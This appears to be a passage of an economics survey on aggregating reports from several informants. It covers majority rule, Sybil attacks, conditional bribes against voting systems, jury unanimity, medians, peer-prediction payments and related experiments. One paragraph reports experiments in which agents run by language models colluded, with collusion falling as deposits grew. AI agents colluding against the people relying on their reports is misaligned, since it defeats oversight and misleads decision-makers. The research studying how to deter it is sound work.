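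Ali and Bohren prove that this holds generally when the dean can choose the committee's size and the number of votes required. If the committee plays its favourite equilibrium, banning discussion does not improve the best result she can achieve. A ban can help if the committee's size is fixed, if she can choose which equilibrium the members play, or if they must all use the same strategy. It can also help if she uses an unusual voting rule, such as one that treats members differently.

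Putting three shopkeepers in separate rooms would not stop them from all calling everything good when the receiver is committed to following the majority, since each only needs to expect the others to do the same.

### One person with several identities

On the Internet, one person can act as a group of senders by creating several false identities and reporting under each of them, which is called a Sybil attack. Arieli and colleagues write that people who build distributed systems generally consider protection against individual deviations insufficient, and expect a blockchain, for instance, to withstand coordinated deviations by some fraction of its users.

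A shopkeeper who controls two of the three accounts on a panel can force a sale by himself. He has no accomplice who could betray him or claim a share of the proceeds.

How many accounts he needs depends on the honest senders. Suppose there are H of them, with accuracy p, and the product is bad. About pH say "bad" and (1 − p)H mistakenly say "good", so he can expect to outvote them with more than

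(2p − 1)H

false accounts. For every 100 honest senders, he needs about 60 accounts if their accuracy is 0.8 and 20 if it is 0.6. A larger panel protects the receiver only if accounts cost something to create. With 1,000 honest senders and an accuracy of 0.8, he needs about 600 accounts, so a price above 1/600 of his profit on the sale is enough to deter him. If accounts are free, the size of the panel doesn't matter.

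If the rule required unanimity, his extra votes would not secure a sale, because one honest report of "bad" would still stop it. But a competitor could then block every sale with a single account.

### A bribe that costs nothing

An outsider can corrupt senders unusually cheaply when they are paid for agreeing with the majority. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes the method and credits it to Andrew Miller. The target was SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which blockchain users vote on whether a claim about the outside world is true. Everyone who votes with the majority receives a payment P, and everyone else receives nothing.

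Suppose the product is bad and the attacker wants the vote to come out "good". He promises to pay P + ε, where ε is a small extra amount, to everyone who votes "good", but only if the majority votes "bad". If the majority votes "good", he pays nothing. A voter then receives the following:

| | Votes "bad" | Votes "good" without the offer | Votes "good" with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes "bad" | P | 0 | P + ε |
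| Majority votes "good" | 0 | P | P |

Without the offer, a voter does best to vote as he expects the majority to vote. The offer makes "good" pay more whichever way the majority votes, so voting "good" is a dominant strategy. If voters care only about the money, they all vote "good", the system pays them P each, and the attacker owes nothing.

An ordinary bribe can fail if voters doubt that enough others will accept it. This one works even on a voter who is sure the attack will fail, because the attacker would then owe him P + ε. The attacker therefore bears all the risk of failure. Voters must believe that the attacker would pay, but he can put the money in escrow or write the promise into a program that pays automatically.

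The payment for agreement sustains the false majority. Suppose there is no such payment, voters have no stake in the decision, and lying costs each of them a small amount c. A conditional bribe above c will tempt a voter who expects the majority to vote "bad". A voter who expects it to vote "good" would get no bribe and would lose c by lying, so he tells the truth. The attacker therefore can't count on winning without paying. If the system pays P for agreement and P is larger than c, the same voter loses P by telling the truth, so he lies too. Voters who do not mind lying are just as vulnerable without the payment, since even a tiny conditional bribe is enough to sway them.

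Buterin considers several repairs. One lets the next round of voting decide whom to reward for the current round, so that the attacker has to corrupt all the later rounds too. But if he actually pays for one round far in the future, voters who expect this have a reason to vote his way in every earlier round. Another repair makes voters put down a deposit, and takes more of it from the losing side when the vote is close. The bribe must then exceed the deposit, so the attacker needs far more money to make his promise credible, but he still pays nothing if he succeeds.

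The voters could also try to exploit the attacker. If 51 percent vote truthfully and 49 percent lie, the truthful voters collect P from the system and the liars collect P + ε from the attacker. But the liars earn more, so the truthful voters want to join them. If enough do, the lie becomes the majority answer and the attacker pays nothing.

A larger group can make bribery cheaper. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman studies attackers who bribe the miners that maintain a blockchain. Earlier work had bounded the necessary bribe by what a miner would lose if the attack succeeded. Newman shows that the attacker can pay less by arranging the attack so that each miner's participation barely changes its chance of success. A small miner also bears little of the total damage.

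The same reasoning applies to senders who want the right decision. Suppose all 101 senders on a panel know that a product is bad, and each would lose 1 if the receiver bought it. If an attacker has already recruited 60 of them, none of the 60 can prevent the purchase by backing out, so each might lie for a bribe much smaller than 1. Majority rule discourages a lone liar because his single report matters little, but for the same reason a small bribe can persuade an honest sender to lie.

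Better-designed payments can resist some collusion. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) looks for payments that keep reviewers honest on a site that collects ratings. In its simulations, making the payments resistant to collusion adds almost nothing to the cost as long as less than a third of the reviewers collude. Once more than half collude, no payment scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium can also make it the colluders' dominant strategy, because they control enough reports to make some lie profitable whatever the honest reviewers say.

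*The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) describes the same pattern in many systems for reaching agreement, which withstand attackers up to a certain size but beyond it may be attacked at no cost. The conditional bribe can still fail, however. If 51 of 101 voters insist on the truth and the other 50 accept the offer, the attacker loses the vote and has to pay each of the 50 P + ε. Buterin observes that Bitcoin's method of choosing between rival versions of its records is open to a similar bribe but had survived, perhaps because attackers could not be sure that enough people would act only for money.

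## Comparison with other rules: unanimity, averages, medians and payments

Majority rule leaves a lone liar almost powerless, but a group with half the reports can usually get what it wants. The receiver could combine the reports in another way or pay for them. Her choice determines how much one liar can change, how many liars it takes to control the result, and how often honest mistakes mislead her. Some rules also require her to know a lot in advance or to spend money.

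### Unanimity

Under unanimity, the receiver acts only if every sender recommends it, so one sender can block an action but cannot bring it about alone. This rule suits a panel of shopkeepers, who all gain from a sale, but not a panel that includes a competitor, who gains by blocking it.

Criminal juries are the best-known users of the unanimity rule. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that the rule can make juries more likely to convict an innocent defendant, even when the jurors are unbiased, although people usually defend it as a protection for the innocent.

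Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each of twelve jurors has seen a sign of guilt or innocence that is right 80 percent of the time, and they all want to convict only if guilt is at least 90 percent likely. The defendant goes free unless all twelve vote guilty. A juror who has seen a sign of innocence can therefore change the verdict only if the other eleven vote guilty. If they are voting honestly, they saw eleven signs of guilt to his one of innocence. The odds of guilt are then about a million to one, so he should vote guilty too.

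If every juror reasoned this way, votes would mean nothing. In the equilibrium where all jurors use the same strategy, those who have seen a sign of innocence still vote guilty about 58 percent of the time. The following table compares the results with honest voting and with a rule that requires only seven votes to convict:

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
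|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 4 in a billion | 93% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 0.7% | 65% |
| Seven of twelve, honest votes | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The seven-vote rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than unanimity with strategic votes. Each juror also does best under it by voting according to what he has seen. Seven signs of guilt out of twelve make guilt 94 percent likely, which is enough for the jurors to convict, but six make it only 50 percent likely, which is not.

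When conviction requires unanimity, a larger jury can convict innocent defendants more often. With the same accuracy and standard of proof, a jury of four convicts 0.36 percent of innocent defendants, and the rate rises with each added juror, approaching 0.84 percent.

The result assumes that the jurors vote without talking, know how accurate the others are, treat anything short of unanimity as an acquittal, and all use the same strategy. If jurors can use different strategies, there is also an equilibrium in which nine of the twelve always vote guilty and the other three vote honestly. It acquits only 49 percent of the guilty and convicts 0.8 percent of the innocent.

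*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds mistrials and discussion among the jurors to these jury models, and both can restore honest voting. Suppose an acquittal must also be unanimous, and a split jury leads to a new trial. A vote for innocence then matters in two situations. It prevents a conviction if the other eleven vote guilty, and it completes an acquittal if they all vote innocent. For a juror who has seen a sign of innocence, the second situation is four times as likely as the first, so he votes honestly if a mistrial is about equally bad in both. But twelve honest jurors who never talked would agree in only 7 percent of trials, so a verdict would take about fifteen trials on average.

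Discussion is more practical. Jurors with a common standard can hold a straw poll, like the hiring committee above, and reach the same verdicts as under the seven-vote rule. The danger that Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe is therefore greatest when panel members report separately, and a receiver who fears collusion is likely to want separate reports.

### Averages and medians

If five senders estimate a quantity and each makes a slightly different error, no number gets a majority. The closest equivalent to majority rule is the median, the middle report when the reports are put in order. If "good" counts as 1 and "bad" as 0, the median of an odd number of reports is the majority's answer. The receiver could also take the mean, or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest reports before averaging (LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, used a version of this).

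Suppose all five senders observe 100, and some of them report 200. The trimmed mean here drops one report at each end.

| Senders who report 200 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 140 | 133 | 100 |
| Three | 160 | 167 | 200 |

A single liar can move the mean to any value he likes but has no effect on the median or the trimmed mean. Three liars are a majority and control the median completely, so it then gives a worse answer than the mean.

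Farokhi, Shames and Cantoni (2015), in *Promoting Truthful Behaviour in Participatory-Sensing Mechanisms*, prove the general results. They consider services such as the traffic app Waze, whose users may want to divert cars from their own streets. Each sender wants the estimate to differ from the truth by some private amount. If the receiver takes the mean of n reports, a sender can make the result 20 too high by exaggerating by 20n. The lone liar above therefore reports 200 if he wants 120. Asking more people doesn't help, because he can exaggerate more. Farokhi and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that even the best linear estimator becomes less accurate as the number of strategic senders grows, and in the limit provides no information about the truth.

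If all the senders observe the quantity exactly, truthful reporting is an equilibrium under the median and under any trimmed mean that drops at least one report at each end. As with majority rule, when the others all report 100, the receiver gets 100 whatever the last sender reports. A trimmed mean that drops ℓ reports at each end withstands coalitions of up to ℓ senders, and the median withstands any coalition of fewer than half the senders.

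Farokhi and colleagues conclude that a committee can recover the truth as long as no single party has a majority. That conclusion is too optimistic if two parties want the same false answer, since both can report it without forming a coalition.

If the senders make mistakes, truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium under either the median or the trimmed mean. Suppose their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. If one of five senders reports an absurdly high number, the median rises by about 1.5 on average and the trimmed mean by about 1.7. Two such senders raise the median by 4.2 and can raise the trimmed mean without limit. The temptation to lie shrinks slowly as the group grows. With 101 senders, a lone liar still raises the median by about 0.06, because some report is always in the middle. In a yes-or-no vote, by contrast, a lone liar matters only when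 the vote is close to a tie, which almost never happens in a large, well-informed group.

When all five senders are honest, this protection adds fairly little error. The typical error is 2.2 for the mean, 2.4 for the trimmed mean and 2.7 for the median.

### What senders know and what they want

Economists often justify medians with a theorem that Hervé Moulin published in 1980, but it concerns people who report what they want, not what they know. Suppose five flatmates each have a favourite room temperature and like other temperatures less the further they are from it. If they set the heating to the median of their reports, someone whose favourite is 22 degrees when the median is 20 can change the result only by reporting less than 20, which moves it further from 22. Naming his true favourite is therefore best for him whatever the others report. Moulin proved that, among rules that treat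 everyone alike and use only the reported favourites, the ones with this property are exactly those that take the median of the reports together with some fixed numbers chosen in advance.

So the theorem does not imply that senders will report facts honestly. If a sender observes 100 but wants the receiver to act on 120, his favourite is 120. Under the median, reporting 120 is never worse for him than reporting 100 and is sometimes better. If all five senders want 120 and report it, the median is 120, although all five reporting 100 is also an equilibrium. The median has the same weakness as majority rule, where a shopkeeper always does at least as well by saying "good".

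Farokhi and colleagues show that the receiver can still learn the truth from a large group of senders who each report the value they want, assuming the senders' biases average out to zero. If every sender wanted 20 more than the truth, the median would be 20 too high.

They also state that reporting one's preferred number is a dominant strategy even for a sender who makes mistakes. Their proof leaves out an inference like the one jurors make. Suppose a sender has observed 100, wants the estimate to be 10 too high, and reports 110. His report matters only if it is the middle one, in which case the truth is probably somewhat above 100. He would then want an estimate above 110, so he has a reason to exaggerate further.

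### Giving a lone dissenter a say

Majority rule also does not eliminate equilibria in which the senders misreport, even when they want what the receiver wants. Suppose the receiver is deciding whether to buy a machine that five employees will have to use. All five know whether the machine is good, and they want it only if it is. As with the three shopkeepers, it is still an equilibrium for all five to call a bad machine good.

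Eric Maskin showed how to remove such equilibria in a paper that circulated from 1977 and appeared in 1999. His mechanism requires at least three senders who all know the state. Each reports the state, names an action he would like, and picks a whole number. If all agree on the state, the receiver does what is best in that state. If all but one agree, she normally follows the n − 1 matching reports, so a lone liar cannot gain.

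Unlike under majority rule, she grants a lone dissenter's request if he would not gain from it in the state the others report. Suppose four employees call the machine good and the fifth asks her not to buy it. He would have no reason to ask this if the machine were good, so she does not buy it. It is then no longer an equilibrium for all five to call a bad machine good, since any one of them can stop the purchase and wants to. But if four senders say "bad" and a shopkeeper asks for a sale, she refuses, because he would gain from a sale even if the others were right.

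If two or more senders deviate, whoever picked the highest number gets the action he named. This rule removes the remaining false equilibria, because anyone who dislikes the result can pick a higher number. When only one sender has deviated, any of the others can trigger this rule by deviating too. The result can therefore be stable only if nearly everyone likes it best. The mechanism works if the receiver agrees with any favourite that at least n − 1 senders share.

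Adding further rules cannot help a buyer whose informants are shopkeepers who want a sale whether the product is good or bad. Any set of reports that is an equilibrium when the product is good is also an equilibrium when it is bad, so if those reports lead to the sale of good products, they also lead to the sale of bad ones. She needs something that makes the shopkeepers' interests depend on the quality, such as a guarantee or a cost of lying.

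The mechanism is also fragile, because two senders who deviate together can start the contest of numbers and win it, even on a panel of 101, where majority rule would easily withstand them. The receiver must also know what each sender would want in every state, and follow rules that may require her to do whatever the sender with the highest number asks.

### Paying for agreement

Payments can give senders a reason to report honestly even if the receiver never learns the state. The simplest scheme pays a sender if his report matches a peer's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explain why this often fails. In their example, a product is good or bad with equal probability, and buyers have a good experience with 85 percent of good products and 45 percent of bad ones. A buyer who has had a bad experience should still expect another buyer to report a good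 one with probability 0.54, so if she is paid only for matching, she will report a good experience too.

Their solution is called peer prediction. The system converts each buyer's report into a forecast of what another buyer will say and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. Reporting a bad experience produces a forecast that the other buyer will say "good" with 54 percent probability, and reporting a good one raises this to 71 percent. Accuracy is scored as the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. A buyer who had a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she is not. The average score is always highest for the forecast she believes, so honesty earns her more on average even if she expects to be in the minority.

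*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* works through an example with dollar amounts. Alice has hired a plumber, and good service is more common than bad. The site pays $1.54 if she and another customer both report good service, $2.62 if both report bad service, and nothing if they differ. If the other customer is honest, she can expect the following:

| What Alice saw | She reports good service | She reports bad service |
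|---|---|---|
| Good service | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad service | $0.60 | $1.60 |

In either case, she earns a dollar more by reporting honestly. Averaged over good and bad service, honest customers earn about $1.40 each. But it is also an equilibrium for all customers to give the same report regardless of the service they received, and they earn more that way. Each earns $1.54 if they all report good service and $2.62 if they all report bad service.

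The remedy there is to compare each report with at least four others and pay the most when all but one of them match it. Perfect agreement earns less because even an excellent plumber occasionally disappoints someone, so honest reports should include an occasional complaint.

### Payments to senders with a stake

Most of this theory assumes that people care only about the payment. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explicitly excludes the case of a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. Miller and colleagues suggest scaling up the payments until they outweigh any outside interest. In their example, a buyer gains only about 0.07 points by reporting honestly, so a point must be worth more than 14 times what she could gain elsewhere by lying.

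Majority rule can make this much cheaper because it reduces what a sender gains from a lie. Suppose the product is equally likely to be good or bad, each shopkeeper is right 80 percent of the time, and the receiver pays a shopkeeper an amount A if his report matches that of a randomly chosen peer. An honest report matches 68 percent of the time and a false one 32 percent, so lying costs him 0.36A on average. Since a sale is worth 1 to him, this loss must exceed his chance of being pivotal. With three shopkeepers, A must be above 0.89, and the receiver pays about 1.8 in total on average, although even perfect information is worth only 0.5 to her. With 21 shopkeepers, an A of about 0.006 is enough, and the total falls to 0.08. With 31, the total is 0.01.

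She can also avoid paying anything overall. Miller and colleagues show that with at least three senders, the system can charge each one for another sender's score, so that the payments add up to zero. The senders as a group then cannot earn more from the scheme by agreeing on an uninformative answer. But shopkeepers who all say "good" would still get their sale.

### Several tasks at once

Payments can do more to discourage empty answers if people judge several similar things. Shnayder and colleagues build on a 2013 scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh. That scheme pays two senders 1 if they agree about the same product, and takes away 1 if one sender's report on a second product matches the other's report on a third. The senders don't know in advance which products count for the reward and which for the penalty.

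If half of the products are good and accuracy is 0.8, two honest senders' reports match 68 percent of the time when they are about the same product and 50 percent of the time when they are about different products, so the senders earn the difference, 0.18, on average. If both call everything good, their reports always match and they earn 0. No pair of strategies earns more than honesty, and the only other pair that earns as much is for both senders to always swap "good" and "bad".

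This guarantee depends on the senders having no other information on which to base their reports. Suppose half of the products come in red packaging, and two senders agree to report those as good and the rest as bad. Their reports always match for the same product and match half of the time for different products, so they earn 0.5, nearly three times as much as honest senders. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and refer to a proposal to check some reports against the facts.

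The scheme also works less well on finer scales. A grader who gives an essay a 1 out of 5 often expects a colleague to give it a 1 or a 2, so both can earn more by reporting 1 whether they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 assessments by students on online courses. The scheme's condition held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more than three. They propose a version that also rewards pairs of different grades that tend to occur together. The designer must know which pairs these are, or estimate them from many reports.

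Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, find a related problem with yes-or-no reports. Reviewers usually see degrees of quality and must choose a cut-off for "good". Under several well-known schemes, most of the equilibria that exist with only two signals disappear when people see finer ones. They design a scheme under which more of these cut-offs are stable.

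Another assumption is that people care only about their average pay. A reviewer who gets a bonus for passing a set score might prefer a riskier strategy to honesty. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) look for payments under which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as misreporting does. They find that no existing scheme does this without strong assumptions, and construct one that does for two-valued signals.

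### Recent work on collusion over payments

Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, calculate how many colluders peer prediction can withstand. In their example, 100 raters each see "high" with probability 2/3, and each rater's pay depends on comparisons with all the others. Raters earn 0.63 on average if all are honest and 0.92 if all always say "high". A smaller group that always says "high" earns more from comparisons among its members but less from comparisons with honest raters, so it needs at least 28 members to gain. It needs 45 if members will join only when they expect to gain whatever they see.

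These thresholds apply to raters who agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot compare what they have seen. Han, Tao and colleagues note that if colluders can share their observations, honesty can fail against a group of fixed size, no matter how many raters there are. A website can make such sharing harder by requiring an answer within seconds.

Comparing reports cannot expose an error that all of them share. If five senders observe 100 and all report 200, they agree as closely as if they had all reported 100. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, study a version of this problem in which sensors report what they measure, but a landowner can manipulate the measurement. The landowner receives credits for carbon stored in the soil, and can dry the ground beforehand to make most sensors read too high. If all the sensors react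 equally, their readings look the same as readings from soil with more carbon.

The solution is to use sensors that react differently to the same manipulation. Suppose each unit of drying raises one sensor's reading by 1 and another's by 2. If they show 110 and 120, the receiver can work out that the true value is 100 and that someone dried the soil by 10 units. But she must know beforehand how each sensor reacts. In tests on 37,280 soil spectra with simulated drying, methods that did not correct for the drying credited up to 57 percent too much carbon, while the estimate by Song and colleagues stayed close to the true value. Their guarantee does not cover reporters who collude.

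*Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a scheme meant to turn colluders against one another. Participants put down deposits and can report a conspiracy they belong to. In experiments with agents run by language models, collusion fell as the deposits grew and almost disappeared with the largest ones. The reports had to be confidential, since agents who feared retaliation kept quiet. Accusers also had to put down a deposit, because otherwise dishonest agents could accuse honest ones for free. Larger conspiracies are less stable under this scheme because more members are tempted to betray them, whereas under majority rule a larger group of liars is more likely to win.

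### The rules side by side

| Rule | What one liar can do | What a group can do | Effect of honest mistakes | What the receiver must know or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Nothing, unless the others are tied | Wins with half the reports, or fewer if honest senders make mistakes | Fall quickly in importance as the group grows | Nothing about the senders' motives |
| Unanimity | Block an action, but not force one | Forces an action only if everybody joins | One mistake blocks a good action, and senders who allow for this approve bad ones | Which way the senders lean |
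| Mean | Get any number he wants | The same | Smallest typical error of the three averages | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | Shift the result slightly if senders make mistakes | Gains real influence once it outnumbers the reports dropped at each end | Slightly larger error than the mean | How many liars to expect |
| Median | Shift the result slightly if senders make mistakes | Takes full control with more than half the reports | Somewhat larger error than the mean | Nothing |
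| Maskin's mechanism | Nothing that benefits him | Two senders can take control | Two mistaken reports start the contest of numbers | What every sender wants in every state |
| Peer prediction | Lie, but at a loss if the payments outweigh his stake | Gains if large enough (28 of 100 in one example) | Accounted for in the payments | How often senders make mistakes, and money to outweigh their stakes |
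| Multi-task payments | The same | Gains by agreeing on an irrelevant feature, but not by repeating one answer | Accounted for, if the scheme suits the grading scale | Several similar tasks, and money to outweigh the senders' stakes |

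## Laboratory experiments on voting, advice and agreement payments

The proofs assume that people work out when their reports matter and act accordingly. In experiments, they do so only some of the time.

### Juries that vote without talking

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction that jurors vote strategically under unanimity. Subjects formed groups of three or six. Each subject received a private signal, then voted on a decision that stood for convicting or acquitting a defendant. Some groups needed a majority to convict, and others needed a unanimous vote. Some groups could deliberate before voting.

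Suppose each signal is right 70 percent of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. Under unanimity, jurors with an innocent signal should vote guilty 31 percent of the time in a group of three and 65 percent of the time in a group of six. Under majority rule, they have no reason to vote against their signals. When subjects could not talk, they behaved roughly as predicted. Those with an innocent signal voted guilty between a third and a half of the time under unanimity, and much less often under majority rule.

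The verdicts fit the theory less well. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Fairly small departures from the predicted votes can explain this. In the example with six jurors, the theory predicts that unanimity convicts 19 percent of innocent defendants, while honest voting under a four-vote rule convicts 7 percent. If jurors with an innocent signal vote guilty 50 percent of the time under unanimity, instead of 65 percent, the wrongful conviction rate falls from 19 percent to about 8. If they vote guilty 10 percent of the time under the four-vote rule, instead of never, the rate rises from 7 percent to 14.

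Stray votes therefore do more harm under majority rule than the proofs suggest. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain both the votes and the verdicts with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake would make little difference to them. A sender's mistake often matters little to him under majority rule, because his report rarely changes the outcome.

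### Talking before the vote

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion. Members' interests were aligned in some groups and conflicted in others. Without discussion, outcomes differed significantly between the rules, in the way theory predicted. With discussion, these differences shrank considerably and groups made better decisions under every rule.

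The subjects sent their messages to the whole group and consistently revealed their private information, even though some groups had conflicting interests. They were more honest than one would expect of people who care only about money, because a member who wants one verdict regardless of the facts has a reason to invent a signal that supports it.

The implications for a receiver outside the group are less clear. Goeree and Yariv's subjects made the decision themselves, so they were telling the truth to fellow voters. Ali and Bohren's hiring committee is also honest in its straw poll, but then uses what it has learned to get the decision it wants from the dean. Discussion can therefore make a panel better informed and also help it mislead the person it advises.

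### Two advisers with known biases

*Communication with multiple senders: An experiment* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested Battaglini's solution for two biased senders and a two-dimensional decision. The participants, 249 students at New York University, played in groups of two senders and one receiver. The state was a pair of points, one on each of two circles, and could take 129,600 equally likely values. Both senders saw the state and each recommended a pair of points to the receiver, who knew their biases and made the final choice.

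A subject earned $20 if the choice matched his ideal point and lost $8 for every 45 degrees of distance from it, down to a minimum of $5. Everyone played five rounds in each role, then five more as receivers, using recommendations from earlier rounds. Vespa and Wilson paid them for two rounds chosen at random.

In the easiest version, each sender was unbiased on a different circle and wanted a point 60 degrees from the truth on the other. The receiver could follow each sender on the circle where he was unbiased, as the council does when it asks one adviser about roads and the other about schools. In the hardest version, both senders were biased on both circles. One wanted points shifted from the truth by −45 degrees on the first circle and +45 on the second, and the other wanted +45 on both.

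The receiver can still work out the truth in the hardest version if each sender exaggerates in the direction of his bias. Suppose the true points are 100 and 200 degrees. The first sender exaggerates by 60 degrees on each circle and recommends 40 and 260. The second exaggerates by 40 on each and recommends 140 and 240. On the first circle, the senders exaggerate in opposite directions, so the 100-degree gap between their recommendations is the sum of their exaggerations, which therefore average 50. On the second circle, both exaggerate upward, so the receiver subtracts 50 from the average recommendation of 250 and gets 200. She can likewise use the gap on the second circle to correct the first. If the first sender exaggerates by another 10 degrees on each circle, both corrections grow just enough to cancel the change, and he gains nothing.

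Vespa and Wilson measured how much the receivers learned on a scale from 0 percent (no information) to 100 percent (always choosing the true state).

| Senders' biases | Information the receiver used | Receiver's average pay per round |
|---|---|---|
| Each unbiased on one circle | 77% | $15.19 |
| Both biased on both circles, unequally | 56% | $11.12 |
| Both biased on both circles, equally | 39% | $9.28 |

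A receiver would have earned $20 with full information and about $5.86 with none. In the last five rounds of the easiest version, receivers matched the state exactly 58 times out of 240. In the other two versions together, they did so once in 665 rounds.

The senders behaved much as the theory predicts, though less consistently in the harder versions. In the easiest version, they were almost perfectly truthful on the circle where they were unbiased and exaggerated by about 50 degrees on average on the other. The receivers caused most of the loss. They treated the circles as two separate problems and did not use the gap on one to learn about the other. When both senders were biased in the same direction, many receivers picked the recommendation that seemed less exaggerated and subtracted a fixed amount from it.

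In an extra version, subjects got more practice, playing 15 rounds as receivers at the end instead of five, but the results were not substantially different. Vespa and Wilson suggest that someone who controls how a question is put to advisers could do better by reframing it so that each adviser has one issue on which he has no reason to lie.

Lai, Lim and Wang ran a similar experiment and, according to Vespa and Wilson, also found that receivers could learn the truth in the simple case. When they restricted the set of possible states so that two recommendations could together imply an impossible state, receivers learned significantly less, as Ambrus and Takahashi's fixed-budget example would suggest.

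### Following the majority of three

Majority rule is much easier for the receiver than Battaglini's solution, because she only has to count. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* comes fairly close to testing whether people do this. Its subjects decide whether to contribute to a shared project of uncertain value. Each has a private signal about the project and receives messages from two others. Since everybody benefits when others contribute, each has a reason to say that his signal is favourable even if it is not.

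The messages were largely truthful even though the senders had a reason to lie. Many subjects contributed if at least two of their three pieces of information (their own signal and two messages) were favourable. A large majority of these subjects did so even when their own signal was the unfavourable one, trusting the two messages over what they had seen themselves.

These subjects were both senders and receivers, and each had his own signal. No experiment appears to have tested the exact arrangement in Arieli and colleagues' proof, where three or more informed senders report to a mediator who follows the majority, or the case of the three shopkeepers. The two-adviser experiments don't test either one, because their senders have different biases and there is no majority when two people disagree.

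### Paying strangers to agree

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested the kind of payment scheme that *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* describes. They recruited 1,988 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money.

Each player acted as a child collecting sweets at one of two equally likely houses, without knowing which. At one house, 20 percent of the sweets were M&M's and the rest were gummy bears. At the other, 70 percent were M&M's. Each child secretly received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown. The clown could not check the reports, so he paid each child according to how their report compared with the others'.

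Players in groups of three or four repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each player received $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round, which was between $0.10 and $1.50. Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules, each of which made honesty an equilibrium.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended in honesty |
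|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, higher pay for agreeing on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Three players, equal pay for agreeing on either | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, less pay if all agree than if one dissents | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% with three against one | None |
| Four players, very low pay if all agree | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

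Under the first two rules, many groups of strangers settled on one answer without talking to each other. Under the second rule, both answers paid the same, but players chose gummy bears because they knew these were slightly more common. Some said afterwards that they did this deliberately.

Under the first rule, a single player who always claims M&M's can give the others a reason to lie. Suppose a second player is honest and the third has received gummy bears. The clown compares the third player's claim with that of one of the other two, chosen at random. The third player earns about $0.60 on average if he is honest and about $1.04 if he claims M&M's. Once he also claims M&M's, the honest player has even more reason to do the same.

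The last two rules paid less for perfect agreement, the remedy from *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*. They stopped most groups from repeating one answer, but no game ended with everyone honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players answered almost at random, perhaps because they could not work out what to do.

Gao and colleagues also had 411 people play alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with 15 to 20 percent under the first, third and fourth rules. The researchers conclude that paying for agreement may do harm when telling the truth takes no more effort than making something up.

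This comparison puts the payments at a slight disadvantage, because people on flat pay had nothing to gain by lying. The payments are meant for people who do have something to gain, such as a shopkeeper who wants a sale, and for people who would otherwise make no effort. They may also work better when the truth is awkward to admit. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of psychologists by John and colleagues, which used the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that compares respondents' answers with their predictions of other people's answers. Psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under this scheme than in a control group.

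Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such schemes and finds limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more honest. Many are too complicated to explain to subjects. Even simple payments for matching may work for a reason that the theory leaves out. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, and someone who wrongly believes he is in the majority has no reason to hide what he thinks.

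### Dislike of lying as a counterweight

Sanesi and Vaccari's proof depends on lying making the sender worse off. A dislike of lying could have that effect, and there is good evidence that people have one. Vespa and Wilson cite Gneezy, who in 2005 compared a game in which people could gain money by deceiving someone with one in which they could take a similar amount without deception. People showed a strong aversion to deception, separate from any concern for the other person's money. In experiments with a single biased sender, senders also tell the truth more often than the equilibrium predicts, and receivers trust them more than they should.

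But the dislike of lying varies by setting. Vespa and Wilson's senders exaggerated freely, perhaps because a receiver who knows their biases expects it. Experiments with two senders do not always find the extra honesty seen with one sender, although receivers remain too trusting. Gao and colleagues told their players that false claims were acceptable and avoided words such as "lying". The false claims also harmed only a fictional clown, and people may feel worse about deceiving a real customer.

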